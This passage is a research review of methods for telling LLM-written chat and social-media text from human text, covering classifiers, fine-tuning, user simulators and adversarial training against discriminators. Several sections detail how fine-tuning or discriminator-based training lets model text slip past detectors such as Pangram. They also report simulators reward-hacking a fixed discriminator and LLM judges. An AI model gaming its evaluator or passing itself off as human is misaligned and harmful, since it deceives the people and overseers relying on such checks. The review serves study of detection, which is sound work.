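The first few rounds of a chat help a classifier nearly as much as independent evidence would, but rounds after the fourth add almost nothing. A person who writes like an assistant probably does so in every round, so a classifier that mistakes them for an LLM won't correct itself by reading more rounds.

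Longer text also helped Fast-DetectGPT, an older kind of detector that measures how predictable a text is. Its accuracy for GPT-4o was 52.3% when it classified replies one by one and 76.0% when it classified the whole conversation as one text. For Llama 3.1, its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 97.9%.

The 98% figure may partly reflect the sources of the human conversations. Some are from Persona-Chat, where paid participants could write at most 15 words per message, while the models were only told to be concise. Others are from English listening exams, so they are closer to scripts than to chat. The detector may have learned to recognise these collections in addition to the models' writing, and the study does not separate the two.

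### Testing whether one speaker influences the other

In *ChatbotID*, Yi, Wang and colleagues start from the idea that two people in conversation affect each other's mood, whereas a chatbot responds to the user's mood without changing it much. To measure this, they use the Granger causality test, which economists developed to check whether one series of numbers helps predict another.

A model first scores the sentiment of each message, which gives one series of numbers per speaker. One regression then predicts the user's next score from the user's own last k scores. Another regression also receives the other speaker's last k scores. If its errors are clearly smaller, the other speaker's messages help to predict the user's. The test statistic is

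F = ((R₁ − R₂) / k) / (R₂ / (n − 2k − 1))

where R₁ is the sum of squared errors without the other speaker's scores, R₂ is the sum with them, and n is the number of messages predicted. A large F is unlikely if the other speaker has no influence.

Chat length strongly affects the result. Suppose k is 1 and the other speaker's scores reduce the squared error from 10 to 8. With 9 predicted messages, F is 1.5, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large 27% of the time. With 39 predicted messages, the same proportional reduction gives an F of 9, and chance would produce a value at least that large only 0.5% of the time. When k is 5, the largest value Yi and colleagues used, the formula gives a result only if each speaker has sent at least 17 messages.

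ChatbotID is a fine-tuned language model that reads the conversation and learns to predict both the label and which of the Granger tests come out significant. On everyday dialogues, it reached 63.2% accuracy when trained on the labels alone, 71.0% with the Granger tests added, and 80.2% when also trained to spot faults such as factual errors.

Accuracy in three collections of dialogues was higher for longer conversations. It was 60% to 61% for conversations of one to five turns, 76% to 79% for six to ten, and 87% to 89% for more than fifteen.

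The main evidence for one-sided influence is seriously flawed because it would look the same even if real users respond strongly to chatbots. Yi and colleagues created the chatbot conversations by having an LLM rewrite one side of dialogues between two people, leaving the other person's messages unchanged. That person had been answering a human, so the chatbot's replies could not have influenced them. The average p-value for the chatbot's influence on the user was 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected with no influence.

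To address this concern, Yi and colleagues tested their detector on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and a real chatbot, and report 79.1% accuracy. This shows that the detector still works to some extent on natural conversations, but not that the influence test is responsible, since the detector also uses the text. WildChat contains no conversations between two people, so either the 79.1% is a detection rate without a matching false positive rate, or the human examples came from another collection and the detector might have recognised differences between the collections.

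### Features that fail on short text

Researchers knew before chat assistants became common that some measures of style need more than one message. *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines* (Kumarage, Garland and colleagues, 2023) compared human tweets with tweets from GPT-2 and similar models, which are now very old. On groups of 1 to 20 tweets, it tested a classifier with hand-chosen style features, a fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder, and a combination of the two.

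| Tweets | Style features | RoBERTa | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1% | 80.7% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 89.1% | 91.9% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 92.7% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 95.8% | 98.1% | 99.2% |

Style features helped most when there was little text, adding 6.8 percentage points to the encoder's accuracy on one tweet but only 1.1 on twenty. The most important features were punctuation marks and counts of words and sentences. Readability and vocabulary variety contributed less, which Kumarage and colleagues attribute to the shortness of tweets.

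Flesch Reading Ease is unreliable on very short messages. The formula starts at 206.835 and subtracts 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence and 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. "Yes please" scores 120, above the normal top of the scale, while "return order" scores 36, the level of a university textbook. The 84-point difference comes from two extra syllables and is not evidence of who wrote the message. Punctuation doesn't have this problem, because a missing full stop is just as visible in a two-word message as in a long one.

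Classifiers that learn from raw text also lose accuracy on short texts, but even these contain some useful evidence. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), RoBERTa's AUROC on scientific writing was 0.874 with 25 characters, 0.969 with 100 and 0.998 with 175. These fragments of formal prose probably contain more evidence than chat messages of the same length. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tested detectors on social media messages, and all of them were more accurate on longer ones.

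Training on short texts helps classifiers judge short texts. In the scientific writing test, the classifiers were trained and tested on texts of the same length. In *EnsemJudge* (2026), a study of Chinese text, a RoBERTa classifier trained specifically on short texts did 21.9% better on the shortest ones than the ordinary version, and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 did 46.8% better. Beyond about 500 characters, extra length made little difference.

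A developer also needs to adjust the threshold for text length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) points out that the scores of human texts spread more widely as the texts get shorter. Suppose a detector's score is an average over the words in a text, and its threshold wrongly flags 1% of 200-word human texts. If each word contributes independently, the scores of 20-word texts vary about three times as much, and the same threshold would flag 23% of the human ones.

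The paper addresses this by setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths and having the detector return "not enough text" at lengths where it could catch too few model-written texts. In customer service, a detector would often have to return that result and wait for the next message.

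## What remains when models are larger, better prompted or fine-tuned

Many of the cues described so far are typical of chat assistants, and a developer can try to change them by using a larger model, writing a better prompt, or fine-tuning the model on human messages. Pagan and colleagues tried all three on social media replies, and their BERT classifier still did far better than guessing. Results from other studies are mostly similar, except for those on fine-tuning.

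### One-sentence replies on three platforms

The human text was 20 real replies from each of 250 X users, 492 users of Reddit's r/politics forum and 59 groups of similar Bluesky accounts. Nine open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had to answer the same posts in one sentence and in the user's style. Eight were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, had 70 billion. All nine are old by late 2026.

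Pagan and colleagues started with the usual method, a prompt that includes a description of the user. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions from the users' earlier replies. The BERT classifier was then right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. They compared this with a plainer prompt and then gave the models more and more help:

| Help added | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
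|---|---|
| Description of the user | Little change, sometimes slightly higher |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | About 2 to 6 points lower |
| Earlier posts by the user that bear on the topic | About 2 to 10 points lower |
| Fine-tuning on the training replies | Mixed, and often higher for base models |
| Choosing the most human-looking of 20 replies | Typically 5 to 10 points lower |

Classifiers were roughly 75% to 85% accurate at distinguishing human replies from those of the Llama, Mistral and Apertus base models at their best settings, before any selection among 20 candidate replies. The instruction-tuned models' replies were less human-like at first but improved more with the extra help, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of model.

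An accuracy of 75% on one sentence is still strong evidence. Five independent replies from the same account would raise accuracy to about 93%, by the formula for combining messages.

The user descriptions probably did little because they are abstract. "Sarcastic and interested in politics" doesn't specify how a person types, whereas ten of that person's real replies show it. The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests worked much better, but it gave concrete rules about length and punctuation.

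To choose among 20 replies, Pagan and colleagues trained a random forest on other users' replies and kept the candidate it rated most likely to be human. This worked less well than one might expect. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, 80% accuracy means that the average scores of human and model replies are 1.7 standard deviations apart, and the best of 20 random draws is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Selection would therefore have closed the gap if BERT had used the same evidence as the forest and the candidates had varied as much as replies in general. But Qwen 2.5's candidates seem to have been too alike to offer much choice, and BERT probably also used word order and phrasing, which the forest's features don't measure.

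### The cues that remained

The features that mattered most to Pagan and colleagues' random forests changed as the models got more help:

| Platform | With a user description | At the best settings |
|---|---|---|
| X | Hashtags, emoji, entropy | Average word length, toxicity, share of capitals |
| Bluesky | Toxicity, word count, average word length | Average word length, lexical diversity, word count |
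| Reddit | Entropy, word count, average word length | Average word length, toxicity, entropy |

Toxicity here is another classifier's score for abusive language. It was among the more important features on all three platforms from the start, and it became more important on X and Reddit at the best settings.

A model can easily correct its use of hashtags and emoji once it has seen how a user writes. Average word length is harder to adjust because it depends on every word in the reply. But a feature's share of the total importance can rise because other differences have shrunk, so the table doesn't show that the models' word lengths moved further from people's.

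The models in this study had instructions to write one sentence and the real users did not, so some of the difference in word count may come from the prompt.

A separate test compared how often people and models used words from 194 categories, such as affection, business and aggression. When given only a user description, all nine models differed from Reddit users in at least 12 of the 20 categories that most often showed a difference. At the best settings, most of the differences on X disappeared, and only three models still showed any. The use of positive-emotion words still differed on X and Bluesky, and the use of negative-emotion words still differed on Reddit.

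Evidence from Pagan and colleagues suggests that emotional tone is one of the lasting signs of machine writing, but it does not support their stronger conclusion that tone is the clearest remaining sign. Average word length, which has no obvious connection with emotion, ranked above toxicity at the best settings. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest models for BERT to detect, yet they differed from people in more word categories than most other models did.

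The word-category tests also don't reliably show which platform is hardest to imitate. They showed the fewest differences on Bluesky and the most on Reddit, but the data included 1,180 human replies from Bluesky, 5,000 from X and 9,840 from Reddit. Smaller differences become statistically significant in larger samples, so the ranking may reflect only sample size.

### Sounding human and saying the same thing

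A model's reply can sound like a particular person but differ in meaning from what that person actually wrote. To measure how similar the meanings were, Pagan and colleagues converted each model reply and the user's real reply into sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated their cosine similarity. This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.

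The settings that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar to the real ones. The median similarity on Reddit fell from 0.25 to 0.20, and on X from 0.18 to 0.16. Perhaps the examples of earlier posts drew the models towards other subjects. Pagan and colleagues then chose among the 20 candidates in two ways, once for similarity to the real reply and once for looking human:

| Platform | User description only | Chosen for similarity | Chosen for looking human |
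|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

They describe this as a basic trade-off between style and meaning, but the selection results suggest that the two are nearly unrelated. The two methods picked the same candidate 5% to 10% of the time, when chance alone would give 5% and conflicting goals should give less. Choosing for similarity also didn't generally make replies easier to detect, and for some models it made them harder. A developer who picks one reply out of 20 can therefore select strongly for either quality but not for both.

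Similarity to one particular reply is also a demanding standard, because two people answering the same post would often say different things. Without a score for two human replies, it is hard to judge how low 0.20 is. An impostor could not choose candidates this way, because that requires knowing what the real user wrote.

### Fine-tuning and model size

Earlier work had more favourable results for fine-tuning. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 2, now a very old model, to write replies challenging hateful Reddit posts. A BERT classifier had an F1 score of 0.99 on prompted replies and 0.86 on replies from fine-tuned models. For two research assistants who read samples of the same replies, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.55.

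Fine-tuning on human text does little to make a model's messages harder to detect if that text is unlike the human messages they are compared with. The classifier's F1 was 0.87 when Llama 2 had been fine-tuned on a collection of replies to Reddit posts that also supplied about half of the human replies in the test, and 0.97 when it had been fine-tuned on replies written by experts.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, found an even larger effect on tweets. They took 11,000 human tweets about disputed subjects such as Brexit and abortion, had GPT-4o summarise the topic and opinion of each, and asked four models to write a casual tweet expressing the same view. They also fine-tuned each model on 2,000 unrelated tweets. A RoBERTa classifier, trained separately for each version, had these accuracies:

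| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% |

Fine-tuning cost at most $26 and took no more than three hours. With only 800 tweets, GPT-4o's figure was already down to 72.3%.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o nearly removed two of the simplest cues, emoji and length. Dawkins and colleagues measured differences on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every GPT-4o tweet has more of something than every human tweet. The difference in emoji fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and the difference in length from 0.60 to 0.08. The difference in hashtags went from 0.26 to −0.29, so GPT-4o now used too few. That may be an artefact, since people who tweet about causes such as #MeToo probably use more hashtags than the people whose random tweets were used for fine-tuning. If so, part of a classifier's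 71.6% could come from the choice of fine-tuning data.

Fine-tuning helped a lot here, but it often did harm in Pagan and colleagues' study. All four models here were instruction-tuned, so they started with an assistant's style that fine-tuning could remove, and the comparison was with a plain prompt. Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning last, after examples and earlier posts had already brought the replies closer to people's. The models it made easier to detect were mainly base models, and their instruction-tuned models tended to benefit. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fine-tuning seems to help most when a model still writes like an assistant.

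In the table, larger models were very slightly easier to detect when prompted, but clearly harder to detect after fine-tuning. A more able model can imitate more kinds of writers, but without examples it tends to write in the default style its developer trained into it. So the sceptics' prediction that better models will become undetectable holds only if someone uses the added ability to imitate a particular group of people.

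Pagan and colleagues' claim that larger models are no more human-like rests on one direct comparison, between two base models from 2024. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B or slightly worse. Together with the results for the prompted models in the table, this is reasonable evidence that size alone doesn't remove the cues. We can learn little from it about what a large model could do with good examples or suitable training.

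### Models trained to write as users

Commercial detectors also treat base and instruction-tuned models differently. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rated base-model text overwhelmingly human, but not text from the instruction-tuned versions. A detector that has mostly learned to recognise assistants can miss other machine text. Base models can still be detected, since the BERT classifier trained on their replies was right at least 85% of the time when those models had only a user description.

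Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, used base models to build simulators that never learn the assistant's role. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of 343,951 WildChat conversations, then trained Llama 3 models to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. The larger of these models is UserLM, the simulator mentioned earlier that wrote too little in general chat.

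They gave Pangram 2,000 opening messages from each source, all between 50 and 200 tokens long, and averaged its estimates of how likely each message was to be human:

| Source of the messages | Average "human" score |
|---|---|
| Real users | 90.2% |
| UserLM, 8 billion parameters | 80.2% |
| UserLM, 1 billion parameters | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to play a user | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted to play a user | 0.2% |

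The prompted models had instructions to be brief, reveal information gradually and make occasional typos, but Pangram still recognised nearly all their messages. Training on user messages made a far greater difference than these instructions.

UserLM's messages still differ a lot from people's, despite its score of 80%. In the customer-service tests of Zhou and colleagues, they scored 31 out of 100 for communication style, about the same as GPT-4o's. UserLM gave 4.8 names, order numbers and similar details per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and expressed certainty in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people. It sometimes slipped out of its role and introduced itself as a customer service agent. A classifier trained on labelled examples from that setting could use all of these differences, whereas Pangram checked for the style of an assistant.

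Customer service was also an unfamiliar task for UserLM, which had learned from general chat. On general chat, it did match people in how much the wording varied between messages, a cue that can't be seen in a single message. Naous and colleagues compared pairs of opening messages and found that about 94% of the words in a pair of real messages appeared in only one of the two. The figure was almost the same for UserLM but 74% for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o kept using the same words for different users.

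Another cue in longer conversations was when they ended. Real users stop when they have what they need, but the prompted models rarely ended the conversation. UserLM predicted the end much better, with an F1 score of 64% against 1% for GPT-4o. As with the small customer simulators at Orange, its success on short openings is weak evidence of how detectable a complete conversation would be.

The starting model also mattered. Naous and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real messages a higher probability. Training from a base model gave lower perplexity than training from an instruction-tuned one, and the 8-billion-parameter base model did better than the 1-billion one. Among the instruction-tuned models, the larger one did worse, with a perplexity of 27.3 compared with 18.5 for the smaller. A larger model may need training on more user messages before it stops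 writing like an assistant, though two models are not enough to establish that.

On the study's six measures of simulator quality, including naturalness, variety and staying in role, greater size again helped consistently only for models trained to simulate users. The larger UserLM beat the smaller one on all six. Among the prompted models, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on three and lost on three, and so did the larger of two Llama models against the smaller.

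### Frontier models as simulated users

None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with the team's own simulator. It repeated Zhou and colleagues' communication-style measure, on which people score 87, so the results can be roughly compared with those for older models from the same companies.

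| Company | Older model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 32 | GPT-5.5 | 55 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39 | Claude Opus 5 | 48 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60 |

The default style of these companies' models seems to be getting closer to people's, but the best of the three is still 27 points short. The trend isn't steady, since GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5. Zhou and colleagues found that outside OpenAI's models, general ability did not reliably predict how well a simulator matched people overall.

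Phan and colleagues also had an LLM judge try to tell human conversations from simulated ones, and had each simulator's writing rated from 1 to 5 for similarity to real users' style. They report only how far the judge's accuracy was from 50%, so the figures below assume the judge did better than chance.

| Simulator | Style similarity | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.92 | 92.3% |
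| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.88 | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.81 | 98.7% |
| MIMESIS-9B | 3.70 | 88.7% |
| Osim-8B | 3.31 | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.33 | 96.3% |

GPT-5.5 matched real users' style far better than Qwen3.5-9B, a small general-purpose model, but the judge identified it at least as easily. Messages rated 3.8 can still differ from real ones in a few consistent ways, and a judge may need only one of them. Phan and colleagues do not report which cues the judge used.

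MIMESIS-9B was the hardest to identify, despite lower style ratings than the three commercial models. It has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 21.2 million examples of human conversation, then on 2,155 conversations in which users had also reported what they were thinking. In the last stage, Phan and colleagues rewarded it for 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as adding requirements late or not answering a clarifying question. Leaving out those behaviours raised the judge's accuracy from 88.7% to 91.0%. MIMESIS-9B's 3.6-point lead over Claude Opus 5 could be due to chance.

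Training on human conversations did not always make a model hard to detect. Osim-8B was also trained on them, and the judge identified it nearly every time. This fits the results for UserLM, which still differed from people in other ways after the assistant's style was removed.

Another test in the same study suggests that commercial models still don't reliably match the pacing of real users. It compared simulated conversations with 600 real ones from WildChat and counted how often the simulated user matched the real one. GPT-5.5 matched the user's persona in 99% of cases, linguistic style in 73%, the way information passed back and forth in 65%, and pacing in 50%. Claude Opus 5 matched pacing in 73%. Checking politeness or punctuation message by message would miss much of this, because pacing shows only over several turns.

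MIMESIS-9B matched people at least 89% of the time on each of these measures, but a judge could still usually identify it in the other test. The two tests used different conversations, so they are only loosely comparable, but a simulator can evidently do well on many specific behaviours and still be detectable.

The commercial models ran with fixed settings and no tuning for each model, so the judge's accuracies for them don't show how well they could imitate people at their best.

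## What happens when a model is trained against the classifier

A developer can also use a classifier for simulated users to improve the simulator. The classifier, called a discriminator in this role, estimates how likely each simulated conversation is to be real, and the developer trains the simulator to raise that estimate. Researchers call this adversarial training. It comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a 2014 design in which one network produces examples and another learns to tell them from real ones.

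### The training loop

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on real users' messages, so that it learns to write the user's next message.
2. Have this simulator talk to a chatbot, and train a discriminator on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations.
3. Reward the simulator for conversations that the discriminator takes for real ones, which lowers the discriminator's accuracy.
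4. Retrain the discriminator on the new simulator's conversations and return to step 3.

Without step 4, a simulator can become easier to detect while its reward rises. Suppose customers answer a chatbot with a question 40% of the time, a complaint 30%, a bare "ok" 20% and thanks 10%, and the simulator always asks a question. The best discriminator labels questions "model" and everything else "human", and is right 80% of the time. The simulator may then learn to complain every time. The old discriminator labels these complaints "human", so the reward is at its maximum. But a new discriminator would label complaints "model" and be right 85% of the time, because people complain less often than they ask questions.

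Retraining the discriminator removes the simulator's reward for complaining. But if the new discriminator has seen only complaints from the simulator, the simulator can go back to asking questions. Including conversations from earlier rounds in the discriminator's training data makes this less likely. Ideally, the simulator would use each kind of reply as often as people do, so that a discriminator trained on its output could only guess which messages were human.

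### A verdict after every message

*DIAL*, from December 2025, used this loop to simulate users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 160,000 real sessions and used a smaller Llama model as the discriminator. The discriminator classified the conversation so far after every user message, so the researchers could see which messages revealed that the user was simulated.

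If pₜ is the discriminator's probability, after message t, that the user is real, the reward for that message is the change in the log-odds:

rₜ = log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) − log(pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁))

A message that lowers the probability from 50% to 20% gets a reward of −1.39. Small gains count for more near certainty because the reward uses log-odds, so a rise from 98% to 99.5% counts about as much as one from 50% to 80%.

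The simulator wrote eight alternatives to each of the two messages with the lowest rewards. The researchers kept a pair of alternatives only if one had a positive reward and the other a negative one, then trained the simulator to prefer the one with the positive reward. They did this for three rounds, each with a new discriminator trained only on the newest simulator. A round took about 2.5 hours of computing on one chip, compared with 55 for the original fine-tuning.

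The table shows how often a new discriminator was right about each version of the simulator, and how often people were:

| Simulator | Discriminator, turn 5 | Discriminator, turn 10 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | about 82% | about 90% | 67% |
| After round 1 | 70% | 80% | 64% |
| After round 2 | 67% | 76% | 56% |
| After round 3 | about 64% | about 67% | 55% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement between predicted and true labels. It equals 2 × accuracy − 1 when both classes are the same size and have the same error rate.

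Three rounds made the simulator much harder to detect, but the discriminator was still right 67% of the time at turn 10, well above guessing. Long sessions were still easy to recognise after two rounds, when the discriminator was right 90% of the time at turn 25, compared with 54% at the first turn. Some of this accuracy may be an artefact, since the discriminator also reads the chatbot's messages. If the real and simulated sessions involved different mixtures of chatbots, the discriminator could use that difference to tell them apart, however well the simulator wrote.

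The human figures come from four annotators. For each simulator, each annotator compared 25 pairs of real and simulated sessions and was told the right answer after every pair. With 100 judgements per simulator, 55% is consistent with guessing, and the fall from 67% to 55% could also be chance. The annotators had an easier task than the discriminator, because they compared two sessions at a time while it judged one.

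Another measurement suggests that the simulator did more than exploit its discriminators. Fine-tuning had made it repetitive, with 73% of the word pairs in a session distinct, compared with 86% for real users. After three rounds the figure was 84%. A discriminator can detect repeated phrases, which seems to be why the simulator came to repeat itself less.

### Fixed and retrained discriminators

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed discriminator with one they kept retraining. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on user messages from WildChat, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. A conversation received a naturalness reward if the discriminator rated it more likely real than simulated. It could receive more for covering everything the user was supposed to ask for and ending at the right time. Conversations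 that copied the instructions or repeated earlier messages received no reward.

The discriminator, an encoder with 395 million parameters, took as input the user's messages and a short description of what the user wanted. Gul and colleagues left out the assistant's messages because different assistants had written them in the real and simulated conversations. This made the two kinds of conversation perfectly separable, so the discriminator could have told them apart without using the user's messages.

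When the discriminator was held fixed, the simulator received the full naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. The researchers read its conversations and found that it had settled on a narrow range of word counts and turn counts that this particular discriminator reliably classified as human.

Gul and colleagues retrained the discriminator every 25 steps while training UserLM-2.0, the simulator they released. Half of the discriminator's training data related to the latest 25 steps and half to earlier stages. They then ran each discriminator on simulated conversations from each stage of training. The simulator learned to fool each discriminator in turn and mostly kept fooling the older ones, while the retrained discriminators could still recognise conversations from earlier simulators. A developer who tested the final simulator with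 an old discriminator would therefore have concluded that it wrote almost like a human.

Gul and colleagues also compared the simulators' message lengths and numbers of turns with those of real conversations, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For UserLM-2.0, the divergence stayed low throughout training, apart from sudden rises after which it fell again. It kept growing for simulators trained with a fixed discriminator or with no naturalness reward, mainly because their messages got longer. Two other versions, which used an LLM judge for the naturalness reward, ended up writing up to 400 words per turn.

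This result needs some caution because Gul and colleagues chose which version of each simulator to keep partly by how well it matched people on length and turns. But that choice cannot explain why the match stayed close during training. UserLM-2.0 also still used a median of 59 words for each thing the user wanted, compared with 34 for real users.

To test the finished simulators, Gul and colleagues trained a fresh classifier for each one and also used Pangram, the commercial detector. The table gives the fresh classifier's average probability that a conversation was real, and the average share of the text that Pangram considered human:

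| Source of the conversations | Fresh classifier | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 96.4% | 85.1% |
| Fine-tuning only | 25.3% | 50.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, no naturalness reward | 6.6% | 34.4% |
| Fixed discriminator | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM judge, rating one conversation | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| LLM judge, choosing between two | 1.0% | 23.1% |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4% | 59.2% |
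| Retrained discriminator, no rewards for coverage or ending | 2.7% | 78.8% |

Training against a fixed discriminator made the simulator easier to recognise than training with no naturalness reward. Retraining the discriminator clearly helped, but a fresh classifier still recognised UserLM-2.0 with more confidence than it did the simulator that had only been fine-tuned. Pangram scored text from the simulator in the last row as nearly as human as real users' text, while the classifier trained on that simulator's output labelled it as simulated with near certainty.

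Gul and colleagues say that reinforcement learning improved the simulator's performance on its tasks "without sacrificing its naturalness", but that holds only under their lenient rule, which passes a conversation if at least one of three classifiers rates it 50% or higher. The pass rate under this rule rose from 68.2% to 71.8%. Two of the three classifiers, the fresh one and another trained on all the simulators together, gave lower scores after reinforcement learning.

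The extra training still had a practical benefit. UserLM-2.0 covered 88% of what the user was supposed to say, up from 76%, and ended 83% of its conversations itself, up from 63%. A developer might reasonably accept a more detectable simulator to get these gains, as long as nobody describes it as more human-like.

UserLM-2.0's score also depended on task size. The fresh classifier gave it an average of 23% when the user wanted only one thing and 5% when the user wanted seven, probably because the conversations with seven were longer. Real conversations scored at least 95% in both cases.

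### Rewards from an LLM judge

A developer can skip the discriminator and ask a general-purpose LLM which reply looks human. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (June 2026) used Qwen3.5-397B as the judge to train Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. If s is the judge's score from 1 to 7, with 7 strongly favouring the simulator's reply over the real user's, the reward was

(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

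The reward is capped at 0.67, so scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn the same. The researchers added the cap because early versions of the simulator learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones. They also penalised replies that were much shorter or longer than the real user's.

In the human test, 360 people saw a user's earlier messages and two possible replies, and chose the one they thought the user had written. The table shows how often they chose the simulator's reply, based on 600 judgements for each figure:

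| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Reward from the judge | 57% | 50% |

If the aim is to be indistinguishable, the best result is 50%, although the researchers treat a higher figure as better. On chat, fine-tuning alone had already reached 50%. Training with the judge's reward then moved the simulator past 50%, and people preferred its replies to the real ones. The margin of error is 5 points, so this is unlikely to be chance. On Reddit, the judge's reward brought the simulator closer to 50%, but the similarity reward did about equally well.

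The cap may help explain the result on chat. A score of 4, which means that the judge cannot decide, earns only 0.5, so the simulator still gains by looking slightly more human than the real user every time. A cap at 4 would remove that incentive.

These results are much better than those of Gul and colleagues, whose judge-trained simulators were among the easiest to recognise. This may be because the two teams used the judge differently. Gul and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model, which picked the real conversation only 71% of the time when they tested its prompt, and they set no penalty for length. Their results are good evidence against using a small judge without a length penalty, but weaker evidence against LLM judges in general.

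The two studies also tested their simulators differently. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* used human judges and another LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which had trained on the simulator's replies. Sonnet was usually better than people at picking the real user, but it may share blind spots with the judge used in training. The paper acknowledges that a simulator could learn to exploit such blind spots instead of becoming more human-like.

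### One safe reply

A simulator can fool a judge that has no unusual blind spot. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point out that if a judge finds some replies more human-like than others, a simulator does best by always giving the most human-like one. Real people give varied replies, including odd ones, so the judge rates them as less human-like than the simulator.

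In the invented example above, suppose the judge rates questions as the most human kind of reply, and the simulator always asks one. The judge picks the simulator whenever the person wrote something else, which is 60% of the time, and half the time when both asked questions, so the simulator wins 80% of the comparisons. Yet a classifier trained on labelled examples would correctly classify about 80% of single replies, because it would learn that the simulator asks questions more often than people do. With five independent replies from the same source, it would be right more than 99% of the time, since a person would ask five questions in a row only about 1% of the time.

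Kang and colleagues suggest that this is how a model could beat real people in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. They conclude that the classifier should compare a whole distribution of real replies with a distribution of simulated ones, and that developers should update the classifier whenever the simulator changes.

Their own experiments show that lack of variety is a real problem. They had seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions each write eight replies to the same Reddit context, and the base model's replies were more varied in every pair. They also compared simulated and real messages using MAUVE, which groups messages by similarity with an embedding model and measures how closely the two sets match in their spread across the groups. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and two sets of chatbot conversations.

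Kang and colleagues take a MAUVE score near 1 to mean that the two sets are statistically indistinguishable. This is too strong, because Pagan and colleagues' trained classifier could still recognise base models' replies. MAUVE can miss differences that the embeddings don't capture. Kang and colleagues similarly advise against giving discriminators inputs that mainly represent what a message says. How people say it conveys more of their mood and character, so they suggest using a language model's full internal state instead.

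### Chatbots that recognise simulated users

A simulator that is distinguishable from real users can also mislead a developer who uses it to train a chatbot. Kang and colleagues warn that if the chatbot's internal activations differ between real and simulated users, training may improve its behaviour only towards the simulated ones. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If every simulated customer writes long, polite messages, the chatbot may learn to ask helpful follow-up questions after such messages but still respond badly to a real customer who just writes "wrong size". Tests with the same simulator would then show an improvement that doesn't extend to real customers.

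They propose giving the discriminator the chatbot's own activations and training the simulator until the discriminator cannot separate real users from simulated ones. The chatbot then could not tell them apart either. Fooling a small text classifier would be less reassuring, because a large chatbot might detect differences that the classifier misses. The idea is sensible, but they have not tested it. Training also changes the chatbot's activations, so the developer would have to keep updating the discriminator too.

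Developers can also check whether chatbots behave the same way with simulated and real users. *DIAL* used GPT-5 to look for problems, such as repetitive questions or unsympathetic answers, in 14 chatbots' conversations. Before adversarial training, the correlation between the chatbots' problem rates with simulated users and with real ones was 0.53. It rose to 0.82 after two rounds and was 0.78 after three. With only 14 chatbots these correlations are imprecise, and a human annotator agreed with only 45% of the problems that GPT-5 reported. Still, this check tests the simulator on its intended use and doesn't rely on the discriminator.

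The same team also trained three chatbots on simulated conversations to reduce such problems. Problems instead became more common with simulated users for all three. With real users, they clearly increased for one chatbot and did not change significantly for the other two. The paper describes the direction of change as consistent for all three, but one chatbot's rate with real users fell slightly, from 1.54% to 1.42%. This experiment used the simulator from before adversarial training, so it cannot show whether such training reduces the risk that Kang and colleagues describe.

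### What a fair test requires

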